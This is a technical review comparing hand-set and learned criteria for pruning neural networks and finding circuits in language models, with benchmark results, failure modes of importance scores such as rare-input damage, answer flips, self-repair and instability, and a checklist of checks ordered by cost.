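On the transformer, the learned methods gave the best translations at low and moderate sparsity, but magnitude pruning was best at high sparsity. Magnitude pruning removed the same share of weights from every layer, whereas the learned methods could remove different shares from different layers. Training with magnitude pruning was 1.24 times as fast as with the gates and 1.65 times as fast as with variational dropout.

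The gates failed on ResNet-50. Across hundreds of runs, the network either kept its accuracy and all its weights, or lost weights and did little better than guessing. Part of the cause is that the gates are random during training but fixed afterward, so a gate that closes on 10% of training draws is open in the final network. When Gale and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on a smaller image classifier, their network was sparse during training but had no zero weights at the end. The way the penalty was set probably also contributed, because Gallego-Posada and colleagues later reached chosen sparsity targets on ResNet-50 with hard concrete gates by adjusting the penalty coefficient λ during training.

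On ResNet-50, variational dropout matched or beat magnitude pruning, and stayed above 70% accuracy with less than 4% of the weights, compared with 76.7% for the full network. But it needed 32 processors for 9.75 hours, about three times the processor time of magnitude pruning. Gale and colleagues then improved the hand-set rule by leaving the first layer whole, removing only 80% of the last layer, and training for 1.5 times as many steps. With these changes, magnitude pruning beat variational dropout at all but the highest sparsities, and scored 76.5% with 80% of the weights removed. Much of the learned criterion's contribution seems to have been choosing how much to cut from each layer, and a person could do much of that by hand. The extra training steps also helped, and the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the layer changes.

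### Language models

Sanh and colleagues got nearly the opposite result when they pruned BERT during fine-tuning. Magnitude pruning did best only at low sparsity, and the gates clearly beat it at high sparsity. This is probably because Gale's transformer was pruned while it learned its task from scratch, so the size of a weight reflected that task, whereas the sizes of BERT's weights were mostly set before fine-tuning began.

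Comparisons of pruning methods for large language models at equal sparsity rarely match the computation each method uses. Wanda's hand-set criterion needs no training, while *MaskLLM* learns its masks by training on large datasets, so a better result from the learned masks could come from the criterion, the extra data or the extra computation.

We also can't tell which kind of criterion works better by comparing figures from separate studies. Huang and colleagues used learned masks to remove a fifth of LLaMA-7B's heads and channels, whereas Sun and colleagues, testing Wanda, removed half of the individual weights from a LLaMA model of the same size. Even the unpruned models scored differently in the two studies.

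### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gave circuit researchers a shared test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its circuit track covers four language models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, on indirect object identification (IOI), arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Everyone uses the same original and altered prompts, and the final test prompts are private.

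The benchmark scores a ranking of components instead of a single circuit, so nobody has to agree on a cut-off. It builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it, and replaces everything outside each circuit with values from the altered prompt. For each circuit C it then computes

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N is the whole network and ∅ is the network with everything replaced. A circuit with f = 1 has the same average logit difference as the whole network. Two scores summarise f across sizes:

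- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f. Higher is better.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1. Lower is better.

CPR rewards circuits that do the task well, even better than the model, while CMD penalises any departure from the model. Three simple cases show how far apart the scores can be:

| Circuits built from the ranking | CPR | CMD |
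|---|---|---|
| Match the network at every size | 1.00 | 0 |
| Double its logit difference at every size up to half the network | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Recover nothing until they contain half the network | 0.25 | 0.75 |

One method can still do well on both CPR and CMD, because researchers may build a different circuit for each from the same ranking. On the benchmark, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) selects connections by signed score for CPR, which favours those that help the task, and by absolute score for CMD.

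Mueller and colleagues tested one learned mask, Li and Janson's uniform gradient sampling. It ran out of memory on the larger models, so they could compare it with fixed formulas on only three combinations of model and task. They also trained a small network to perform indirect object identification (IOI) with a circuit they had specified in advance. For that network, the score is the probability that a connection in the circuit ranks above one outside it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

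| Criterion for connections | CMD, GPT-2 on IOI | CMD, Qwen-2.5 on IOI | CMD, Qwen-2.5 on multiple choice | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ablation, one at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
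| Random order | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

The learned mask was about as good as integrated gradients on indirect object identification (IOI) and clearly worse on multiple choice, where the benchmark has only 110 training prompts. Integrated gradients, using five gradient evaluations per prompt, had the best average over the whole benchmark. A variant of integrated gradients that varies internal activations instead of the inputs scored highest on the known circuit, at 0.81.

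Exact ablation often did worse than the gradient formulas that approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they ran it on fewer prompts, since it is slow, and because it tests each connection alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. The gradient formulas also score each connection alone, so the shortage of prompts may matter more. The learned mask considers many connections at once, but it did not always rank them better.

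### Combining the two

By late 2025, the better entries on the benchmark often combined learned and hand-set criteria. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the benchmark in which one team started Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over connections, from integrated-gradient scores. This raised CPR from 1.85 to 2.37 for GPT-2 on IOI and from 1.63 to 1.71 for Qwen-2.5, but left it at 1.16 on multiple choice. CMD hardly changed. Averaging these trained scores with three gradient scores raised CPR further, to 2.43, 1.88 and 1.19 respectively.

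The rule for selecting connections can matter as much as the scores. Another team kept gradient scores and changed only the selection rule. It discarded connections whose scores changed sign when it resampled the prompts, and reserved a fixed share of the circuit for connections with positive scores. CPR for Llama-3.1 on IOI improved from 2.08 to 2.39, but CMD on multiple choice got much worse, from 0.14 to 0.45.

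The formulas have also improved. *When Attribution Patching Lies* adds a second-order correction to attribution patching. The corrected method beats both plain attribution patching and integrated gradients on CPR and CMD in five of six settings. The main exception was the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model on IOI.

### A learned ranking at the top of the leaderboard

In September 2026, a learned method took first place by a wide margin. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives every component one trainable score. Each training step draws a random number k and converts the scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that add up to k. Training then adjusts the scores to keep the logit difference high. Because k varies, a single run produces one ranking for circuits of every size, without the need to choose λ.

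The version for connections had an average CPR of 5.6 on the official leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up. But a circuit that copies the model exactly has a CPR of 1, so on average these circuits exaggerate the model's preference several times over. The training objective was the logit difference, and a larger logit difference also raises CPR.

Arora and colleagues point out this weakness in CPR and also note that it measures circuit size on a linear scale. Circuits between 0.1% and 2% of the network, the range that interests most circuit researchers, therefore account for only 1.9% of the score. They add a measure that gives small circuits more weight and counts how often the right answer still outranks the alternative. On this measure, their method beat integrated gradients for some kinds of component and scored slightly lower for others. Older learned masks, trained for one sparsity,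 did worse than even a single activation-times-gradient score. Training such masks at many sparsities and combining them took about 50 times as much computation as the new method and still gave worse results.

A month later, *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compared the same method with a new one, JuntaLearner. JuntaLearner also learns one score per component, but it trains by switching off sampled sets of components and looking for the sets whose removal does the most harm. The sets start large and shrink during training. On the benchmark's 12 combinations of model and task, the published Matryoshka circuits had the higher CPR. But their average CMD works out at about 0.92, against 0.24 for JuntaLearner and about 0.72 for randomly ordered connections, so on this measure the leaderboard's winner is further from the intact model than a random ordering is.

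Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ranked the attention heads of three models on five tasks, using three measures that favour small circuits. Faithfulness is f, capped at 1. Removal is how much of the behaviour disappears when only the circuit is replaced. Specificity is removal minus the average damage that the same replacement does to other tasks.

| Criterion for heads | Faithfulness | Removal | Specificity |
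|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact ablation of each head, signed | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Attribution patching, signed | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Exact ablation of each head, absolute | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Attribution patching, absolute | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

JuntaLearner and exact ablation score almost the same when exact ablation sorts by signed effect. Sorting by signed instead of absolute effect, a hand-set choice that takes no computation, raises attribution patching's removal score from 0.39 to 0.56. That is a larger gain than switching from signed attribution patching to JuntaLearner. JuntaLearner does better with settings tuned for each task, reaching 0.54 on specificity, but that figure comes from whichever setting scored highest on specificity.

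The two learned methods perform differently, as expected from how each is trained. Matryoshka attribution replaces everything outside the circuit during training, as the faithfulness test does. JuntaLearner replaces the circuit itself, as the removal test does. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner did better than Matryoshka attribution on removal in 12 of the 15 combinations and worse on faithfulness in 8.

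Better-controlled evidence supports testing components in sets. According to a statistical model fitted to the training runs, starting JuntaLearner with large sets improved all three measures on all three models, compared with training it on single components throughout. The learned method is also faster once the network is large. On Llama-3.1, training took at most 16 minutes on the slowest task, while exact ablation took 97 minutes. On the two smaller models, exact ablation was 2 to 8 times faster.

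### Edge Pruning against ACDC

Edge Pruning beat ACDC most clearly on the IOI task, where its circuit matched the model as closely as ACDC's did but was less than half the size. Both methods replaced the values of removed connections with values from altered prompts, but only Edge Pruning can restore a connection after removing it.

A smaller circuit with the same output could still be a worse description of the network, so it is useful to test methods on networks whose circuits are known. Edge Pruning recovered the true circuits of compiled networks, but ACDC and other searches have also done so when given a suitable replacement value. These results are therefore better evidence about the choice of replacement value than about whether learning helps. The benchmark's trained network with a known circuit is a harder test, and there the learned mask scored 0.74 and plain attribution patching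 scored 0.73.

### SPD against APD on toy networks

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) uses a trained importance predictor, while its predecessor, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), uses a gradient formula with a top-k rule. The two can be compared because Bushnaq and colleagues applied SPD to the same toy networks that APD had decomposed. In the simplest networks, which compress 5 features into 2 neurons or 40 into 10, each component should equal one column of the weight matrix.

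SPD's components pointed in exactly the right directions, and their lengths averaged 0.993 and 1.010 times the true lengths in the two networks. APD's were about 0.9 times the true length in both. Bushnaq and colleagues then added an identity matrix, which passes activations through unchanged, to the middle of each network. SPD still recovered the columns, with lengths at most about 3% off. In the smaller network it also found exactly two subcomponents for the identity matrix, the minimum needed to build it. APD failed on these networks. SPD also decomposed a network that spread its computation over three layers, while APD struggled with it.

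These results can't be credited to learned importance alone, because SPD changed several things at once:

| | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| Components | vectors as large as the network | rank-one pieces of single matrices |
| Importance | gradient formula | trained predictor |
| Selection | top k per batch | penalty on importance |
| Ablation during training | unselected components fully off | random partial ablation |
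| Penalty on component size | yes, through singular values | none |

The last change alone might explain the difference in length. APD's penalty on singular values falls whenever a selected component shrinks, while SPD penalises only the importance values. Isolating the effect of learning would require keeping SPD's rank-one pieces and random masks and replacing only its predictor with a gradient score.

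The right answer can also be hard to know. The columns and the identity matrix are safe to test against because their role follows from how the network was built. The right answer is less clear for the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, because APD split its output matrix into roughly one part per function and SPD found a single block. Braun and colleagues had argued for one part per function based on APD's result. Bushnaq and colleagues write that they were originally unsure which description was true, but in their 2025 paper they prefer the single block because SPD found it.

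The SPD paper gives three reasons for the change: SPD's input subcomponents reproduce each neuron's contribution more closely, they don't partly respond to a second feature as some of APD's did, and the results fit a theory that was still unpublished. The first two reasons favour SPD's decomposition overall but don't directly show whether the output matrix is one mechanism. In a two-layer version of the network, SPD's neuron contributions were systematically a little too large, and the paper describes the cause as unknown.

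It is unclear how the network handles 100 functions with 50 neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues expected one input subcomponent per function because the network performs better than it could by giving each neuron one function and ignoring the other 50 functions. They refer readers to Bhagat and colleagues (2025) for further discussion of how it may do the task. If the network does not compute 100 separate functions, one subcomponent per function is the wrong standard for the input matrix too, and a decomposition that meets it may only match the researchers' expectations.

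The toy results also don't show how SPD would perform under harsher tests. Bushnaq and colleagues noted in 2026, when they introduced adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), that no one applying SPD had measured reconstruction under worst-case ablations.

### Requirements and typical failures

| Criterion | Data needed | Compute | Choices people still make | Scope of the verdict | Typical failure |
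|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size | none | almost none | share to remove; how to group weights | all inputs | removes small weights that act on large inputs |
| Wanda, SparseGPT | a small sample of text | minutes to hours, without training | share to remove; sample; grouping | inputs similar to the sample | ignores what later layers do with a change |
| Exact ablation, including ACDC | pairs of prompts | at least one run per component | prompts; replacement value; threshold | one task | misjudges components that interact |
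| Gradient estimates | pairs of prompts | a few passes per prompt | replacement value; signed or absolute scores; circuit size | one task | gives a needed component a score near 0 when the output is saturated |
| Learned mask | pairs of prompts or labelled examples | one training run per task | λ or target size; training objective; replacement value | one task | fits the ablation and the measure used in training |
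| Importance predictor (SPD, VPD) | for a language model, millions of passages | one long training run, then one pass per input | penalties; predictor size; how to choose masks | each input separately | misses harmful combinations that training did not test |

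## How importance scores go wrong and how to detect it

Most tests of a removal compare averages, such as mean accuracy or mean logit difference. Several kinds of error barely change these averages, and different checks reveal them.

### Components that matter only on rare inputs

A component that matters on one input in a thousand adds little to an average, so most scores rank it low. For example, Wanda scores a weight by |W| · ‖X‖. Suppose two weights are equal in size, but the first acts on an input that equals 10 on one token in 1,000 and 0 on the rest, while the second acts on an input that always equals 0.5. Over N tokens, ‖X‖ is about 0.32√N for the first and 0.5√N for the second, so Wanda removes the first weight before the second. But on the tokens where the first input is 10, removing the first weight changes the neuron's output 20 times as much as removing the second. If the calibration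 sample contains no such token, the first weight's score is 0.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, documented the effect in image classifiers. They trained 30 copies of ResNet-50 at each level of sparsity, using magnitude pruning during training, and tested them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They checked whether each class's accuracy had changed by significantly more or less than the overall accuracy. They also counted the images for which the most common prediction among the pruned copies differed from that of the unpruned ones.

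| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change | Images with a changed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 0%, with weights rounded to 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |

At 70% sparsity, overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, but accuracy on more than a third of the classes changed by a different amount from the average. Relative to that average, some classes gained and others lost. The average loss was far larger than the average gain, so the damage fell on relatively few classes.

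Some of these counts are noise. Testing 1,000 classes at the 5% level should produce about 50 significant results by chance, so the 68 classes at 30% sparsity mean little. Rounding the weights to 16 bits barely affects a network, yet about 2,000 images still changed, probably because of ordinary variation between groups of trained models. The class and image counts at 70% and 90% sparsity are well above these levels.

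The affected images were hard even for unpruned networks, which classified only 39.8% of a sample of them correctly. When 85 people examined 1,230 images, they judged that 44% of the affected ones required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. They also judged that 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others. Pruning therefore damages the network's handling of unusual cases, but some of the changed predictions are for images with no good answer.

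Recent studies of language models find similar damage. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, pruned three models and asked them questions about people from different social groups. The text never gave enough information to answer, so the right choice was always "unknown". They compared the share of stereotyped answers with perplexity, which is e raised to the average cross-entropy and is lower for better models. Removing half the weights with Wanda had these effects:

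| Model | Perplexity | Stereotyped answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.37 → 4.52 | 28.2% → 51.9% |
| Gemma-2-9b | 8.94 → 13.10 | 6.5% → 6.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.44 → 5.66 | 14.9% → 14.4% |

Pruning damaged Mistral least as measured by perplexity, but Mistral was the only one of the three models to become much more biased. Rath and Maliakkal conclude that a smarter pruning method is more dangerous because it hides the damage. One model out of three is weak evidence for a general rule, and on Phi the less sophisticated method, magnitude pruning, did worse. It raised Phi's stereotyped answers to between 32% and 35% in every category, although perplexity also rose to 37, which would have been a warning. Which criterion causes hidden damage seems to depend on the model.

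Average error can also fall while large differences between groups remain. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), removing two encoder layers from the speech recogniser Whisper lowered the average word error rate from 21.6% to 21.1%, but removing four raised it to 25.2%. The gap between Asian and Black speakers was already 13.5 percentage points before pruning, and grew to 18.0 after four layers were removed. The average reflects the overall harm from removing four layers, but not which speakers are harmed most. *Less Is More?* (2025) reports that pruned language models can also summarise opinions less fairly even when their measured performance holds up, and that the pruning method affects fairness more than the calibration text does.

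Exact recall of memorised passages seems especially fragile under pruning. *Pruning as a Defense* (2025) pruned the small language model Pythia-160m and measured how often it reproduced passages it had memorised. Perplexity rose by 12%, from 24.4 to 27.5, while the share of memorised samples fell by 78%, from 0.8% to 0.18%. The paper presents this as a gain for privacy. It did not test factual knowledge, but a similar loss there would harm anyone who needs the model to recall a rarely mentioned fact.

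Safety training may also depend on few components. According to the studies that *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reviews, removing 1–5% of neurons can seriously weaken a model's safety behaviour with little effect on its general abilities. Those studies looked for safety-critical neurons, so they don't show that ordinary pruning removes them. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) comes closer to showing this. It pruned vision-language models with standard criteria, including Wanda and SparseGPT, and then restored a small number of neurons important for safety, which generally recovered over 27% of the safety lost to pruning.

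Evaluators can report results separately for each class, group and kind of request, and test rare but important behaviour on its own, but these checks only cover cases somebody has thought of. Listing the inputs on which the pruned and original networks disagree, as Hooker and colleagues did, can also expose unexpected problems, and it requires no correct labels.

### Answers that change while accuracy stays the same

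A network's accuracy can stay nearly the same after compression even when its answers change, because newly right answers can offset newly wrong ones. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues call both kinds of change flips in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024). They mainly studied quantization, which stores a network's numbers with less precision. Accuracy usually stayed within 2% of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

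Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right balance, even though a wrong answer that changes at random on a four-option question has only a one-in-three chance of becoming right. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the margin, the difference in probability between the model's two most likely options. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the margin averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more often. With one 4-bit format, 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones changed.

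Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. After compression, 30 right answers become wrong, 30 wrong answers become right, and another 30 change from one wrong option to another. Accuracy is still 60%, but 90 answers have changed, including 60 that flipped between right and wrong.

Pruning has the same effect. When Dutta and colleagues pruned a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 with Wanda, flips rose steadily as they removed more weights, while accuracy hardly changed. Perplexity can also hide changes, because tokens that become more probable offset tokens that become less probable. Both measures can mislead people who replace a model with a compressed copy and expect it to behave as before. In a test of open-ended conversation, quantized models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals, so the changes were not harmless.

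A related measure counts how often the model's most probable next token changes. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared this rate with two distances between the original distribution p and the altered distribution q. One was KL divergence. The other was total variation:

TV = ½ Σ |p(t) − q(t)|, summed over all tokens t

The comparison covered 802 altered copies of 19 models, including copies pruned with magnitude, Wanda and SparseGPT. The share of changed tokens was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 and 95% of the ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. An average total variation of 0.08 therefore means roughly 8% of the top choices have changed.

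KL divergence is harder to interpret. A disturbance of size ε shifts the gap between the two most likely tokens in proportion to ε, but KL divergence grows with ε². Raising KL divergence from 0.01 to 0.04 therefore about doubles the number of changed tokens. The conversion from KL divergence to changed tokens varied fourfold between models and texts. When Almeida Felicio compared compression methods across different models and texts, the method with the lower KL divergence changed more tokens in 11% of cases, while the method with the lower total variation did so in 1%.

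The match with total variation holds only on average. Changing the probabilities of three tokens from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 gives a total variation of 0.2 without changing the top choice. The ratio fell below one on computer code for two of three new models. Neither distance measures how much harm a changed token does, which can range from none to ruining the whole answer.

Some answers change even without compression, when the software is restarted or the inputs are batched differently. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small models that make decisions, describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that counts only the changes beyond this background rate. If rerunning the original model changes 1% of answers and pruning it changes 6%, the excess is 5 percentage points.

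### Parts that compensate after an ablation

In self-repair, the rest of the network restores part of the output lost to an ablation. An important head can therefore get a low importance score. Backup heads cause self-repair in GPT-2 small, for example, but it has other causes too.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) ablated the three Name Mover Heads, which copy the correct name to the output in indirect object identification, and compared each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after the ablation. Two heads accounted for 39% of the recovery in the logit difference. These heads normally reduce the probability of a name that earlier heads have predicted. Without the Name Movers there was less to reduce, so they subtracted less. Some other heads behaved more like backups, contributing only after the ablation.

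Suppose the Name Movers add 3 to the logit difference and the suppressing heads subtract 1.5, for a total of 1.5. After the Name Movers are removed, the suppressing heads subtract only 0.3, so the total is −0.3. The logit difference has fallen by 1.8 instead of 3. The 1.2 gap is self-repair, even though no other head can copy the name.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested for self-repair on ordinary text, using Pythia-1B and a million tokens of its training data. For each head, it compared the loss of the head's direct contribution to the output with the actual change in the logit after resample ablation. To avoid measuring noise, it used only the 2% of tokens on which the head's direct contribution was largest. The rest of the model partly offset the removal of many heads in the later layers. Partial repair also appeared in other model families and sizes.

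Self-repair can mislead a researcher who switches off a head to find out whether it produces an unwanted behaviour. If other heads compensate, the behaviour continues, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the head has no part in it. In pruning, removing the head may be acceptable at first, but the compensating heads then matter more than they did in the intact network. Scores computed before the removal underestimate these heads, so using those scores to prune further is risky.

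Comparing a head's direct contribution with the total effect of removing it takes little more compute than the ablation itself, and a large difference is a sign that the importance score may be wrong. A stronger test is to remove the head together with its suspected backups, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* does.

Random controls also provide a baseline for judging the size of an ablation's effect. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) studied Geneformer, a model trained on the activity of genes in single cells. It ranked 324 attention heads by how well their attention matched known relationships between genes. Removing the top-ranked heads did less harm than removing 20 random ones. The paper concludes that the signal is spread across the whole network. The comparison alone could also mean that the ranking measured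 something irrelevant to the task. Either explanation is a reason not to treat the top-ranked heads as the mechanism.

### Different sets that pass the same test

Two searches can return different circuits for two reasons. The network may contain several sets of parts that pass, as with a redundant pair, or the search may have too little data to find the best set. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) calls the first case non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data. The paper measured how much circuits change between samples, an instability that more data might reduce, and warns that finding it does not prove non-identifiability.

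Non-identifiability occurs in small networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes how Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained small MLPs to compute logical functions and listed every valid explanation of each network. They found several circuits with no error, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that fitted the same network. Listing every explanation is impossible for a language model, so finding one successful circuit doesn't show how many others exist.

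Sampling noise is also large. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* found that a connection's effect varies widely from prompt to prompt, and that gradient estimates add to the variation. The average effect was often smaller than its spread. Suppose two connections have average effects of 0.020 and 0.018, each with a standard deviation of 0.05 between prompts. With 100 independent prompts, the difference of 0.002 has a standard error of about 0.007, so their measured order is close to random. Separating them by two standard errors would take about 5,000 prompts. A cut-off between them would select different circuits of the same network from different samples of prompts.

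The researcher's own choices add further variation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the ablation, the measure of harm, the threshold, the prompts and several other settings, using only options from published implementations. The resulting circuits had an instability score of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size (lower is more stable), so the searches did find something. But the circuits' agreement on what they did was almost exactly at chance, with a kappa of 0.01, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The study covers one model and one task.

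There is some evidence of stability at the level of whole attention heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work on GPT-2 medium in which two tasks with no shared vocabulary had about 78% of their most important heads in common. Researchers who disagree about individual connections may therefore still agree about many of the heads.

Parameter decomposition has the same problem. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD from five random seeds and matched each subcomponent with the most similar one in another run, using cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). The average similarity was 0.48 for the u vectors, 0.52 for the v vectors and 0.28 for the whole rank-one matrices. Untrained subcomponents gave 0.13, 0.13 and 0.01, so the runs agree far more than by chance but often find different pieces.

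For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders, which replace each MLP layer with a much wider layer where only a few units are active at once. With their usual training, per-layer transcoders agreed much better across seeds, at 0.81. But 57% of the units in a small transcoder had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% for VPD, which suggests that the larger transcoder had split them. So a method can return the same units from every seed but different ones when its size changes. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a single correct decomposition exists and give more weight to faithfulness than to agreement between seeds.

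*Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes guarantees that a circuit will stay the same when the dataset changes within set limits. This would address instability caused by the choice of samples, but not non-identifiability. If components A and B are redundant, a search that always tests A before B will keep the same one every time, so the circuit can be perfectly stable and still omit the other.

One check is to repeat the selection on resampled prompts, and with new seeds if the method is random, and record how often each component is chosen. Keeping only the components chosen in every run can give a worse circuit than a single run would. If each run keeps either A or B, the components common to all runs will soon include neither, and the resulting circuit fails. Two components that each appear in about half the runs, but almost never together, are probably substitutes.

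### Importance predictions on unfamiliar data

A criterion fitted to one kind of data may not suit another, and this also applies to fixed formulas. *Enabling On-Device Medical AI Assistants via Input-Driven Saliency Adaptation* (2025) pruned half of two medical versions of the language model Gemma 7B, each tuned on a different collection of medical text. In the version tuned on MedQuAD, perplexity rose by 61% on MedQuAD and by 85% on the other collection. The version tuned on the other collection showed the opposite pattern: perplexity rose by 53% on its own text and by about 16% on MedQuAD. Testing on unfamiliar data can therefore reveal more damage than testing on the tuning data, but does not always do so.

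Importance predictors are trained networks, so they can also be wrong on unfamiliar inputs. For example, VPD's predictor might give a low importance score to the component that handles such an input.

VPD's importance predictor shows no sign of having memorised its training passages. With random masks, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.238 on evaluation text and 0.242 at the end of training. But the language model and its decomposition were both trained on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, so these figures don't establish how accurate the predictor would be on a language the Pile hardly contains, or on a prompt written to confuse it. The pronoun experiment doesn't establish this either, because it moved a fixed set of subcomponents from one prompt to another without testing the predictor.

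Poor results on new data could come from the predictor or from the subcomponents. Three runs on the same text would help to separate them:

1. Keep every subcomponent fully on. Their sum is almost the original network, so the output should match on any text.
2. Keep only the subcomponents with importance above 0. If the output is now much worse than on familiar text, the predictor has rated too many of them unimportant.
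3. Fit new importance values directly to this text, with every subcomponent available, including those the predictor rated 0. If a set of the usual size now survives worst-case ablation, the predictor was at fault. If the fit needs far more subcomponents than usual, the decomposition itself suits this text badly.

Each comparison should be with the original model's output on the same text, because cross-entropy alone would mix the decomposition's errors with the original model's difficulty with unfamiliar text.

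### How fixed and trained scores fail

You can predict a fixed formula's errors from the formula itself. For example, Wanda will undervalue a weight whose input is rarely active, and a gradient score will be near 0 where the output is saturated. You can then construct inputs to test for these errors. A trained score's errors can't be derived this way, because training accepts any values that do well on one particular test, including values that do well only because of gaps in the test.

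Bushnaq and colleagues' transcoders show how large those gaps can be, although a transcoder replaces computations instead of scoring them. When replacements stand in for all four MLP layers, each can read either the clean activations of the original model or activations that already contain errors from earlier replacements. Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders for each condition and tested them in both. The table gives the increase in cross-entropy, with the best result for the condition used in training:

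| Method | Condition used in training | Other condition |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean activations | 0.18 | about 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | 0.32 | about 1.6–2.2 |

The transcoders trained on activations with errors had learned to offset one another's mistakes as well as to imitate the layers. VPD's increase was between 0.32 and 0.42 in both conditions, probably because its random and worst-case masks expose it to many different ablations during training. Some transcoders still beat it in the condition they were trained for. VPD also has weaknesses, as its collapse under longer worst-case searches shows.

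A trained score needs a test that differs from its training, such as one with another replacement value, another measure of harm or a stronger optimiser. Fixed formulas need such a test less often. But if a researcher tries twenty formulas and publishes the one with the best benchmark score, they have fitted the choice to the benchmark by hand, and that formula needs a separate test too.

### Which error is worse

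Suppose an auditor wants to establish that a model contains no mechanism for deceiving its users. A criterion labels 200 of the model's 10,000 components important on the test prompts, and the auditor studies only those. If 20 of the 200 are false retentions, the auditor does about 10% more work than necessary. If one of the other 9,800 is a false removal, the auditor never examines it, and it may be part of a deception mechanism. A claim that a model is safe or fully understood also covers the components outside the chosen set, so a single false removal can make the claim wrong. The evidence that safety behaviour can depend on a few per cent of the neurons makes this a practical concern.

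When the aim is a short explanation, wrongly keeping a component does more damage than wrongly removing one. A method that labels every component important would pass every ablation test but explain nothing. Keeping a smaller number of unneeded components also misleads people, because they tend to look for a role for each part they are shown. Shi and colleagues could delete about half of the connections in the published Greater-Than circuit with little effect, so a reader who tried to explain each connection may have been explaining many that contributed little to the task.

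### A checklist in order of cost

For pruning, the checks up to and including the one on new data are usually enough, because the pruned network always runs with the same parts missing. A claim about how the original network works also needs the later checks. The order is approximate, since the computation each check takes depends on the size of the network and the number of components.

| Check | Error it can reveal | Extra cost |
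|---|---|---|
| Count changed answers in both directions, and subtract the changes from rerunning the intact network | flips behind a steady accuracy | one more run of the intact network |
| Split the results by class, group and kind of prompt, and read the worst cases | damage to rare inputs | labels for the groups, and reading time |
| Remove random sets of the same size | a ranking no better than chance | several runs |
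| Test on data from another source, with separate tests of safety and factual recall | scores that suit only the original data | new test sets |
| Run worst-case ablations, increasing the number of steps | sets that pass only mild tests | tens to hundreds of forward and backward passes |
| Compare direct and total effects, then remove suspected backups together | self-repair | at least one run per component, and more for groups |
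| Repeat the selection on resampled prompts and with new seeds | unstable or interchangeable sets | one full selection per repeat |
| Retrain the subcomponents and predictor from new seeds | a decomposition that depends on its starting point | one long training run per seed |
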